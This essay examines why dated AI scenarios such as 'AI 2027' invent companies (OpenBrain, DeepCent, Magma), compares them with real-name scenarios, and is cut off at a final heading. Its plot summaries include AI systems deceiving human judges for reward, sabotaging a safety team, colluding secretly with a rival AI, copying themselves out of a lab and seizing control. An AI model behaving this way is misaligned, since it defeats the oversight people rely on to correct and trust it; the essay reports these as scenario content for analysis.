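# Invented AI companies in dated AI scenarios: OpenBrain, DeepCent, Magma and the case for real names

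## Dated AI scenarios and the companies invented for them

A dated AI scenario is a story of how artificial intelligence develops, with events tied to particular months or years. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito, and by the end of 2027 it has reached superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Most of the action takes place inside a fictional company called OpenBrain. Writers of these scenarios often centre the story on a stand-in company, meaning an invented firm that takes the place of a real AI developer.

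### Scenario, forecast and novel

A scenario writer has to pick one date and say what happens on it, while a forecaster can spread probability over many dates. The forecaster might give a 10% chance that machines can do all of an AI company's coding by the end of next year, a 30% chance by the end of the year after, and some chance that they never will.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title had been their most likely single year (the mode), and that their medians were somewhat later. If the probability peaks in 2027 and then declines slowly through the 2030s and beyond, 2027 is the most likely single year even though more than half of the probability falls after it. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the same milestone. The team also thought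 that progress through 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they depict.

A long scenario also depends on many steps all happening as described. If it has twenty steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty happen is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. Real scenarios have far more than twenty steps, and few of those steps are as likely as 90%, so authors can write one without contradicting themselves while thinking it almost certainly won't happen exactly as written. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the detail is still useful, because writing out the whole scenario raised questions they had missed, and concrete claims let people check years later who was right.

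That checking separates the genre from a novel. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of companies, governments or AIs. Unlike a novelist, they can be wrong about their figures, such as OpenBrain's 2026 revenue of $35 billion and its computers' peak power draw of 6 gigawatts. Kokotajlo had already written a scenario of this kind in August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and his team points to what it got right, including American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The genre still overlaps with fiction, though. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the content of *AI 2027* to make it engaging, and the team jokes that the fun parts are his.

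A dated scenario doesn't have to be a prediction, either. On 9 July 2026 the same group, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, released a sequel, *Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a prescription for slowing everything down. In *Plan A*, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they stand behind their account of what would happen if governments did. So readers can't tell from the dates alone which parts of a scenario its authors stand behind.

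### The main stand-ins

The name MoogleBook comes from a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. A MoogleBook researcher starts an automated training run to satisfy a reviewer, keeps it small enough that he needn't report it, and goes out to the bars. While he sleeps, the system copies itself to a computer outside the company. MoogleBook supplies the hardware, the live internet connection and the lax supervision. The story is set in "A.D. 20XX", and its headings give elapsed time (one second, one minute, one hour and so on) rather than dates, so it is more similar to a dated scenario than an example of one.

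Magma appeared the same year in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which set out to show how ordinary training methods could end in an AI takeover. Transformative AI is her term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future by speeding up science and technology. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, by having people reward it for good performance on a wide range of tasks. Alex becomes a capable planner and comes to understand how it is trained. Because human judges make mistakes, Alex earns the most reward by always looking safe and by deceiving the judges when that earns more. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, its staff lose track of what the copies are doing, and the copies seize control.

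Cotra calls this story very unlikely in its exact form. In her mainline picture, progress is slower and different models specialise in different work. She often imagines the story taking place in the late 2020s but gives no specific dates.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, later used the name Magma in his nearcasts, his word for answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. An informal 2025 plan for a responsible AI developer also used the name. Cotra's Magma takes only the obvious precautions, whereas the company in the 2025 plan aims solely to reduce the risk of an AI takeover and could drop out of the race to do so.

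OpenBrain and DeepCent date from April 2025, when they appeared in *AI 2027* as the leading American and Chinese developers. *AI 2027* uses the name OpenBrain to avoid singling out any existing company, and imagines OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. Of the four stand-ins, only these two appear in a dated scenario in the strict sense, and they are the ones people usually argue about.

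### The plot of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is building the biggest datacentres the world has seen by late 2025, and it concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. The scenario measures the payoff with an AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. China, short of chips, starts pooling its researchers in a collective under DeepCent in mid-2026, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and by June the multiplier is 10 and most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Trailing American companies release weaker systems in July and lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on its side. Agent-4 follows in September, with a multiplier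 of about 50, and is better than any human at AI research. It is also misaligned, with goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Company and government form a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the system that replaces them both wipes out humanity, starting with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and the President gives the company most of the computing power of its five closest American rivals. OpenBrain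 rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee of humans stays in control.

### Placeholder, composite, disguise

Invented companies differ in how closely they resemble real firms. Magma, as Cotra wrote it, is a placeholder that could be renamed Company X without changing her argument. It has no headquarters, chief executive, history or named rival. Its few traits come directly from her assumptions. It tries to train the most powerful model it can, and its safety work covers little beyond day-to-day behaviour.

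DeepCent, whose name combines DeepSeek and Tencent, is a fictional company with features of several real developers. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues list those two and Alibaba among the Chinese firms with strong projects, and say they made up DeepCent to avoid picking one. Later in the plot, the Chinese developers merge, and the country's best researchers all end up in a collective led by DeepCent.

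A thinly disguised company is one real firm under a false name. A small, clear example is ÜberNous, the European division of MoogleBook in Branwen's story. *Nous* is Greek for mind, and most readers in 2022 would have recognized the division as DeepMind, then Google's sister company in London.

Most names support more than one of these readings. Branwen surely built the name MoogleBook from Google and Facebook, but the company itself is mostly Google. Its researcher trains on Google-designed TPUs, the charts of his run are in Google's TensorBoard software, and it has a London laboratory. What Magma suggests has also changed between scenarios. One reader of the 2025 plan remarked that its Magma sounded most like Anthropic, because it both advances capabilities and publishes safety work. Cotra's original Magma has no details that would support such a guess.

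OpenBrain is the hard case. Going by the authors' own introduction it is close to a placeholder, a label for whichever American company happens to be ahead. Going by the name it is a composite, OpenAI crossed with Google Brain, a research group that Google has since folded into DeepMind. The details lean towards OpenAI:

- A chart of training runs puts OpenBrain's Agent-1 directly after GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are OpenAI's models.
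- OpenBrain's rulebook for its models is a "Spec". A footnote gives that as OpenAI's word, where Anthropic has a "Constitution".
- Another footnote explains the alignment team by pointing to Superalignment, a team that OpenAI used to have.

Kokotajlo once worked at OpenAI, and the authors list experience there among their inputs. But OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by June 2027, a phrase from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. OpenBrain is probably best described as a composite, based mainly on OpenAI, in a role that any leading company could fill.

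Whether OpenBrain is read as a disguised OpenAI or as a placeholder for whichever company leads affects which objections count. "OpenAI would never behave like that" is a serious objection if OpenBrain is a disguised OpenAI, but if it is a placeholder, the author can answer that some other company would be in the lead and would face the same pressures.

### Real or invented names, one leader or several

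The table sorts these stories by two separate choices: whether a company has a real or invented name, and whether the story has one leading company or several with none clearly ahead. The leading company is the developer with the most capable AI at that point in the story, including unreleased models.

| | One leading company | Several companies, none clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented names** | *AI 2027*, with OpenBrain in front; Cotra's Magma as the extreme case, with no named rival at all | No full example. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes near it in December 2027, when DeepCent draws level with OpenBrain |
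| **Real names** | No example among these stories | Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have similar models in 2022 |

In a story that filled the empty cell, Google DeepMind, say, would be ahead in September 2027, find evidence that its best model is working against the company, and carry on regardless. Writing that story would mean accusing particular people, which partly explains why the cell is empty.

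*AI 2027* uses the real names of Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the *New York Times* and the US Department of Defense. It invents names only for the AI developers at the centre of the plot, and it leaves the trailing American companies unnamed.

An author can change the leading company's name without changing how many companies lead, or the reverse. If "OpenBrain" became "OpenAI" on every page, the competitors would still be three to nine months behind and the plot would be the same, though OpenAI's lawyers might object. Splitting OpenBrain into three equally capable firms with made-up names would give no real company new grounds for complaint, but the plot would no longer work as written. Chinese spies would have three places to steal from, and a 6–4 vote on one company's committee would no longer decide what happens to the most capable AI in the country, because two other companies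 would have one just as good.

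## Why authors invent a company

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that they invented OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid "singling out" a real company, and they give no other reason. The day after the scenario was published, a columnist repeated this explanation in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) and added that OpenBrain was a composite of the leading American labs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander have all given long interviews about the scenario, but none of them seems to have said more about the name.

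"Singling out" is vague. It could mean blaming a company, advertising it, or betting that it will win. The way AI 2027 uses names clarifies the phrase a little, because the scenario doesn't avoid real AI companies in general. Its first page reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, within five years. It also compares DeepSeek's R1 model with OpenAI's o1. The invented names begin where the scenario starts making up conduct that could embarrass a developer.

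In the story, for example, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 is typical of a fast-growing technology company with 3,000 staff. It can stop minor attacks from capable hacking groups but not a determined government. The plot depends on that weakness, because Chinese spies steal Agent-2 a year later. Since OpenBrain is invented, the description is a guess about what security at a leading developer would probably be like. If the company were OpenAI, the authors would be making a claim about OpenAI's own security team and would need evidence for it.

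### Magma and arguments about any company

The best case for a stand-in comes from Magma, because the argument around it is conditional. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity.
- One training method, in which people reward a model for good results on many kinds of task, keeps working as models grow, until the models can advance science on their own.
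- The companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She finds the second assumption plausible but doesn't defend it in the essay. She adopts the first and third without believing them, because she wants to know what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

Whatever follows from these assumptions applies to any company that satisfies them. Someone proving that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees can draw a single triangle, ABC, and the proof covers every triangle as long as no step relies on the shape of that one. Cotra uses Magma in the same way. If Magma's staff catch Alex trying to seize control, their easiest response is to give it a large negative reward. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient and calculating, so that the next warning sign is harder to see. That step depends on how Magma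 trains Alex and on a habit of correcting bad behaviour with more training, so it would be the same whoever founded Magma and whatever else the company sold.

A real name would weaken the argument. If Magma were Google, readers would ask whether Google is that careless. Some would decide it isn't and stop reading, even though Cotra only assumes the carelessness for the sake of argument and doesn't believe it either. Staff at other companies could agree with every step and conclude that only Google has a problem.

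Cotra also has an answer for readers who want more realism. Her story makes several deliberate simplifications, such as having Magma train Alex from scratch in one giant run. She doesn't think a more realistic story would change her main conclusions unless it changed one of the three assumptions. The same test applies to a company's name. If it matters that the company is Google, that should be because Google would break one of the assumptions, say by pausing at the right moment, and then the debate should be about whether companies will pause. This test depends on Cotra's claim that her assumptions cover everything important.

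Karnofsky took over the name Magma for his nearcasts, "for concreteness", and added his own conditions. In his version, Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it roughly as Cotra describes, and they have some room to delay for the sake of safety. Staff at any real company can check whether these conditions apply to them.

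This defence applies only partly to OpenBrain, whose story depends on much more than a training method, including weak security, a friendly President and rivals who are months behind. Cotra claims only that her conclusion follows from her assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues present all of this as a plausible forecast, and it is harder to forecast a race without some view of which companies are competing.

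### Reasons that other people have inferred

A popular guess is that authors invent a company because they don't know which one will lead. A commenter on *Most questionable details in AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this is why the name is generic, and that OpenBrain is dominant by definition because the story follows whichever company is dominant. The guess has some merit, since if an author gives the likeliest company a 40% chance of leading in 2027, a story that names it has a 60% chance of being wrong about its main character. DeepCent shows the benefit of an invented name. In July 2025, three months after *AI 2027* came out, the Chinese company Moonshot, which the DeepCent footnote doesn't list, released a model called Kimi K2. A commenter quoted in the critique *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* pointed out that the plot would survive if Moonshot turned out to be China's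 leader, because its team would still merge with the others.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because scenario writers often commit to unlikely details. In August 2026, Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team had forced themselves to pick one specific goal for their misaligned AI. He recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If they could accept odds that low for the goal, they could have picked OpenAI as the leader.

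An invented company might also keep the attention of people at every laboratory. An essay about Google would probably make Google's staff defensive and let people elsewhere think the warning didn't apply to them. Cotra doesn't give this as her reason for inventing Magma, but it fits her aims. She writes that many researchers and executives at AI companies don't seem to expect a takeover in her scenario, or at least that she can't tell what they expect, and she worries that some companies will race ahead unless researchers reach a shared view.

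It fits *AI 2027* less well. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the scenario seems less wild to people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind than to outsiders, because many of them expect something similar. He partly wanted to alert everyone else. Those readers have no employer to defend, and a familiar name might have got their attention faster.

#### Accusing or promoting a company

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after its own safety team catches the model sabotaging their work. Agent-4 is fictional, so nobody at OpenAI or Google has made that decision, and it seems unfair to write the scene with their names in it.

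Yet the same group accuses real people elsewhere. The introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the 2026 sequel that sets out *Plan A*, describes two dangers of the race: people could lose control of superintelligent AI, or a tiny group could gain unprecedented power. *AI 2040* says that, as a best guess, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and are going ahead anyway. That conduct would be about as serious as anything OpenBrain's managers do. But an essay can hedge the charge, give reasons for it and spread the blame over four companies, while a story would have to narrate one company's misconduct as if it had happened.

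They also seem comfortable with real names in a happier plot. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, existing companies such as Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI train AI under joint American and Chinese supervision. So far the group has avoided making one real company responsible for a catastrophe.

Using a real company's name could also advertise that company. OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion by the end of 2025, and in the slowdown ending the President gives it most of its rivals' computing power. If the company were called OpenAI, those events might appeal to OpenAI's investors. The invented name only partly prevents this, because some readers see OpenAI behind it anyway. SE Gyges, for example, reads the story as a variation on an OpenAI business plan.

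#### The authors' own ties

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast released with the scenario, Alexander told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI then told Kokotajlo to sign an agreement not to disparage the company or lose his stock options. Kokotajlo refused, with millions of dollars at stake. Alexander said the story became a national scandal and OpenAI agreed to stop imposing the restriction on employees.

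With that history, any real name would have caused trouble. Readers could have suspected Kokotajlo of taking revenge on his former employer if OpenAI had ended the world in *AI 2027*, or of protecting his old colleagues if Google had. But it seems unlikely that he invented OpenBrain out of fear of OpenAI, given how much he had risked to stay free to criticise the company.

Alexander takes the refusal as a strong sign of honesty. SE Gyges gives it less weight, arguing that someone who leaves OpenAI over safety disagrees with it on at least one serious point but may still share most of its assumptions. An invented name doesn't remove those assumptions and may make them harder to notice, since readers who take OpenBrain for a generic company have less reason to ask which parts of it come from OpenAI.

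Karnofsky also had ties to AI companies. When he wrote the nearcasts, his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, and he had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. Using either company's name instead of Magma would have raised questions about his motives, although he doesn't give this as a reason for inventing a company.

### Defamation and fiction

None of the scenario authors discussed here appears to have cited legal risk as a reason for inventing a company. It is still an obvious guess, though the law supports it only a little.

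In the United States, a company can sue over a statement that damages its reputation. It has to show that the statement is about the company, that readers would take it as fact, and that it is false and harmful. A company as famous as OpenAI would probably also have to show that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

A work can be libellous even if it is called fiction. The leading case is *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, which a California appeal court decided in 1979. Paul Bindrim was a psychologist who ran group therapy sessions in the nude. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one, after agreeing in writing not to write about it, and then published *Touching*, a novel in which a psychiatrist called Simon Herford runs similar sessions. Herford looked different from Bindrim and was cruder and more bullying. Bindrim sued for libel and won, and the appeal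 court upheld the finding. The judges asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim, acting as the book described. People who knew Bindrim's sessions had recognised him, and recordings of the real sessions resembled scenes in the novel. Mitchell's attendance also counted against her, because it meant she knew which parts she had made up. A court could apply the same test to an invented company that resembles a real one.

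So a false name protects an author less than one might expect. If OpenAI sued over OpenBrain, its lawyers could cite the footnotes about the Spec and the Superalignment team as evidence that readers would recognise the company. They would find it much harder to show that anyone took the plot as fact. Mitchell's readers could believe that she was describing something Bindrim had done, but nobody reading *AI 2027* in April 2025 could believe that a company had already built Agent-4, which the scenario dates to September 2027. A prediction can hurt a company's reputation, but it is difficult to prove false on the day it appears. The risk is greater in passages about the present, such as a statement that a named company's security is poor today.

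There is better evidence that the group worries about publicity. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says he stayed off the sequel's list of authors partly so he could discuss it freely "with less PR blowback". This explains a decision about his own byline, but it doesn't show why the group invented the name OpenBrain.

### The single leader needs its own reason

The case for an invented name holds even if that company shares the lead with others. Cotra's argument applies to every company that meets her assumptions, however many there are. Even Kokotajlo's worry about power doesn't depend on there being a single winner. On 80,000 Hours, he described a future in which one to five companies, each running a million copies of its smartest few AIs, leave almost every decision to about ten minds.

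*AI 2027* gives a reason for OpenBrain's name but none for its lead over the other companies. Lifland gave one when AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the story had a single company clearly ahead. As Lifland remembered it, OpenAI was probably ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and their default was to predict that things would stay similar. They therefore based the invented company's lead on a real one's. The race seemed to be getting closer as publication approached, but the team kept OpenBrain's lead because such a big change would have affected the whole scenario.

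## The case for naming real companies

*AI 2027* modelled OpenBrain's lead on OpenAI's, so it could have used the name "OpenAI" and spared readers the guessing. The three main arguments for real names are that people can check claims about a real company, readers will guess which company is meant anyway, and authors who name a real company have more reason to use the facts about it. These arguments apply whether the story has one leading company or five.

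### Magma's odds

Lifland and a co-author once worked through Karnofsky's version of Magma. Each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Lifland said 25% and his co-author said 56%. They guessed that a few months of full-time thinking might move Lifland's estimate to somewhere between 10% and 50%, and his co-author's to somewhere between 42% and 78%.

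It's hard to think of an event that would show whether Lifland's estimate or his co-author's was closer. The estimates apply only to a company that meets Karnofsky's conditions, including a gap of six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy transformative AI. Several companies might fit, or none ever might. Lifland and his co-author also gave no date after which Magma would count as having succeeded. If humanity didn't survive, Lifland's estimate would look better, but probably nobody would be left to compare the two. If humanity survived, the co-author's would look better, but only modestly, since survival is about 2.2 times as likely under the co-author's estimate (56%) as under Lifland's (25%).

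Writing "Anthropic" instead of "Magma" would tell readers only which company the estimates are about, but it would help them more in checking the steps behind those estimates. The co-author gave Magma a 50% chance of having advanced AI assistants that could help with alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its developers intend. If the AI wasn't aligned by default, the co-author thought Magma had a 50–90% chance of fixing it with those assistants and a 10% chance without them. Using the midpoints of the co-author's ranges, Magma's overall chance of success is about 80% with the assistants and 42% without. The assistants make a large difference to the estimate, and outsiders can learn something about a real company's assistants. For example, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed its technical staff and the median answer was that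 AI doubled their coding speed.

### Grading OpenBrain

That review came out in February 2026. To grade their scenario, Lifland and his colleagues had to match OpenBrain to a real company, and for the financial predictions they used OpenAI. OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted for OpenBrain. Its valuation was behind, because OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and OpenBrain is already worth that much in June. AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. The review didn't name the leading company, and a reader asked how they could grade the prediction without doing so.

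OpenAI was a reasonable choice, but they made it after seeing the results. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog later listed reported figures for early 2026, when OpenAI had more than $25 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $840 billion, while Anthropic had about $19 billion and a valuation of $380 billion. With those figures, someone could make the scenario look accurate by picking OpenAI or overexcited by picking Anthropic. By April, according to Distill Intelligence's *AI Leaders Weekly Briefing* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly overtaken OpenAI with annualized revenue above $30 billion, so Anthropic had become the choice that made the scenario look better on revenue.

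There's no sign that the group picks companies to flatter itself, and Kokotajlo can be quite strict about his own work. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) predicted that by 2026 Mormons would have built a separate set of internet services called the Christian Coalition, with its own email, social network and payments. When he discussed the essay with Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), she pointed out that Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky all exist. He could easily have claimed a hit, but he considered the prediction a failure. Still, readers shouldn't have to rely on an author being this strict.

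### A rule for picking the company

An author who likes stand-ins can reply that an invented name doesn't prevent scoring. If the name stands for "the leading American AI company" and the author explains beforehand how to pick that company, anyone can score the claims about it.

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), set up by a user of a site where people bet play money on future events, included a bet on OpenBrain's revenue. The user defined OpenBrain as the leading AI company in the United States at the time. When a trader asked what would happen if the leader was a division of a larger company, the user decided to count only revenue from AI services, such as Gemini subscriptions. Another trader asked whether 2026 revenue meant the total for the year or the annualized figure in December, and the user chose the total. The definition still doesn't make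 clear whether "leading" means having the best models or making the most money.

The authors of *AI 2027* could have avoided these problems by publishing a rule in April 2025, such as this one:

- The candidates are all American companies that train their own general-purpose AI models. A division of a larger company counts, but only with its revenue from AI products.
- At the end of each quarter, the leading company is the one whose best model scores highest on a capability index. The authors choose the index in advance, and no candidate may run it.
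- An unreleased model counts from the day the company finished training it, as long as the index's publisher tests it within a year. The final grade therefore comes a year late.
- If the top two scores are within the index's margin of error, no company leads that quarter. Any claim that one company was clearly ahead is wrong, and graders report every other result for both companies.
- All claims about OpenBrain in a given quarter apply to the same company, including claims about its revenue, valuation and security.
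- Revenue for a year means the total from January to December.

The definition of revenue matters because AI companies grow so fast. OpenBrain's annualized revenue climbs from roughly $18 billion to $55 billion over 2026. If that growth were steady, it would take in only about $33 billion during the year.

If the top American companies really were at most two months apart, there would probably have been no leader under this rule at the end of 2025. The prediction that OpenBrain would lead would have been clearly wrong, and graders would have had to report OpenAI's revenue alongside a rival's. But companies can train their models to do well on a particular index, and a public index may not measure how much a model speeds up research inside the company, which matters most in *AI 2027*. The rule also wouldn't be enough to score the Magma odds. Graders would still need a way to tell that a company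 is a year away from transformative AI, and a date by which it has avoided catastrophe.

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a leader by naming several companies. In December 2024, Cotra recorded her predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey that included a question about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Because the question named the companies, nobody had to decide afterwards whose revenue to count, and she could report on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her estimate had been much too low.

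### Readers who recognise the company

SE Gyges, the critic who compared *AI 2027* to an OpenAI business plan, reads OpenBrain as a lightly disguised OpenAI and the story as a pitch to investors. On this reading, the company performs a miracle and becomes very profitable just before it would have gone bankrupt. By October 2027, OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion and brings in $191 billion a year. In the slowdown ending, the government effectively shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's main American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. SE Gyges also argues that the story would look different with Google in the lead, because it would be more likely to use a greatly improved model internally than to sell it directly to the public.

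A commenter called S.K. answered the critique point by point, and several of the answers are good. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write in a footnote that they hope their story doesn't come true, which would be strange in a pitch. SE Gyges had also misread OpenBrain's early-2026 multiplier of 1.5 as a 50% advantage over competitors, when it compares OpenBrain with and without AI help, and conceded the mistake. S.K. added that the government might merge the rival projects with OpenBrain's, so the rivals' researchers would keep some influence. S.K. also said the plot would still make sense with a different company in OpenBrain's place.

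That last answer doesn't settle which company readers picture. SE Gyges replied that the story invites people who don't follow the industry closely to think of OpenAI and DeepSeek, and gave Vice President JD Vance as an example. Vance had told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read the story. But in the passage SE Gyges quotes, Vance worries about China and doesn't mention any company, so the passage is weak evidence either way.

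SE Gyges has a better argument about candour. Parts of *AI 2027* are about how a few people at OpenBrain could use its AI to seize power. SE Gyges argues that if the authors fear OpenAI is trying to do this, they should say so plainly and make it the main point. S.K. replied that two expandable sections of the scenario deal with power grabs. But those sections are about OpenBrain, and a reader who takes OpenBrain for a generic company won't read them as a warning about OpenAI. A year later, Kokotajlo's group named four chief executives in the introduction to *AI 2040*. That made the accusation more clearly, and it didn't require putting any real company in the story.

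S.K. seems to accept that people confuse OpenBrain with OpenAI. In S.K.'s own scenario, rival companies' AIs end up in one joint project, which S.K. says removes the confusion.

This evidence is anecdotal. SE Gyges saw OpenAI in OpenBrain, another reader thought Magma in the 2025 plan sounded most like Anthropic, and the Manifold user took OpenBrain as a placeholder, as AI 2027 asks readers to do. These are only three people, and people who write comments or set up bets about AI scenarios aren't typical readers. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers or run an experiment to find out which company they had in mind.

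Researchers could test the effect of an invented name inexpensively by giving several groups the same chapter and changing only the company's name (OpenBrain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Company X). They could then ask readers which real company they pictured and how likely they thought the events were. If most of the OpenBrain group pictured OpenAI and gave the same odds as the OpenAI group, the invented name would be making very little difference. If their answers were spread across several companies, it would be working as intended.

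Even if most readers did recognise OpenAI, the author could keep the invented name and delete the clues, starting with the footnotes about OpenAI's Spec and its old Superalignment team. The company would then be more like Cotra's Magma, and the story would lose some of the detail that makes it believable.

### What a real name adds

The blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* in early 2025. It's a dated scenario that uses the real names of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

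L Rudolf L generally starts from something true about a company and works out what the company would do next. OpenAI depends heavily on consumers, so free models from Meta and DeepSeek threaten it. It responds by trying to build an AI office worker that could bring in more than a tenth of world GDP. xAI can work closely with engineers at Tesla and SpaceX, so its models become good at engineering design. Google has plenty of its own chips and a steady income from its older businesses, which lets DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, use computing power for mathematics and physics.

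A scene set in late 2027 shows the benefit of this. Anthropic's leaders meet President Trump and other senior officials to present a model called Claude Epic, which they believe is artificial general intelligence. The officials don't see why it's such a big deal. OpenAI and Google have been telling them that AI has mostly passed that milestone and that what remains is its slow spread through workplaces. Each company has its own reasons for what it tells the government. Google, for example, regards self-improving AI as science fiction, but mentions it at press conferences when doing so raises its share price.

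Part of the benefit comes from having several companies in the story, since an author could write the same scene about three invented ones. But using real names meant that L Rudolf L couldn't give OpenAI whatever business the plot needed, and anyone reading in 2025 could check whether OpenAI depended on consumers.

But the facts don't cover everything, and L Rudolf L fills the gaps with guesses about real people and companies. In the scenario, Sam Altman plays down self-improving AI because he wants it to get as far as possible inside OpenAI before the government gets involved. Readers can't check that motive, and attributing it to him is the kind of singling out that Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to avoid. The scenario also guesses that attackers target OpenAI because Anthropic's security is excellent for a private company, though a security expert could at least investigate that claim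 about Anthropic.

Some of the details about companies have aged badly:

- **Gemini 3.** In the scenario, Google's model is good but a disappointment. Google did release it in 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on a broad capability index, as Planned Obsolescence notes.
- **Anthropic's profile.** L Rudolf L has the rest of the industry paying surprisingly little attention to Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. By April 2026 it had reportedly passed OpenAI in revenue, and banks and central banks were rushing to assess the risks from its newest model, according to LifeArchitect (2026).
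- **OpenAI's product names.** The scenario has OpenAI releasing o5 in late 2025 and o6 a year later. OpenAI went with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in 2025.

One prediction looked wrong in 2025 but much better in 2026. In the scenario, Anthropic keeps its largest Claude 4 model secret from the start, mainly because it costs so much to run. The real Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 on sale in May 2025, but in April 2026 it released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. The main reason it gave was the model's large jump in capabilities. Cost was also a factor, since *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic describing the model as very expensive to serve.

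These misses are embarrassing, but we can only see them because L Rudolf L used real names. If the scenario had said MoogleBook's new model was disappointing, a generous reader could have matched MoogleBook to whichever company had a bad year.

A more serious objection is that facts about a company go out of date. From OpenAI's dependence on consumers in 2025, we can infer something about its plans for 2026 but much less about its plans for 2032, when it might have different managers and products. L Rudolf L's scenario partly reflects this, since it doesn't mention any companies in the mid and late 2030s.

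### Real names without the research

Using real names doesn't force an author to research the companies, though *A History of the Future* might give that impression. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, names OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind in one sentence of its section on 2022, where they all have huge models trained on images and video as well as text. After that, the developers are mostly "corps" or "tech companies". Nvidia comes up because it makes chips, Facebook as a possible target of regulation, and Google as a supplier of software to small businesses. None of the named companies has a strategy or makes a decision that affects the plot, and Kokotajlo could have swapped OpenAI and DeepMind without changing anything else.

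Even this light use of names dated quickly. Kokotajlo published the essay on 6 August 2021, and Facebook renamed itself Meta that October. In 2023 Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind, so two of his four developers became one.

The essay still scored well. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) went through its predictions year by year and judged 7 out of 9 totally correct for 2022, 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024. Most of Kokotajlo's claims were about the technology or the industry as a whole, such as how much the largest training runs would cost, so it didn't matter which company was which. When he had trouble grading himself, it was because he hadn't given numbers. He told Collier that he had probably overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories, but that his predictions weren't quantitative enough to show by how much.

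## What a story with one leading company assumes

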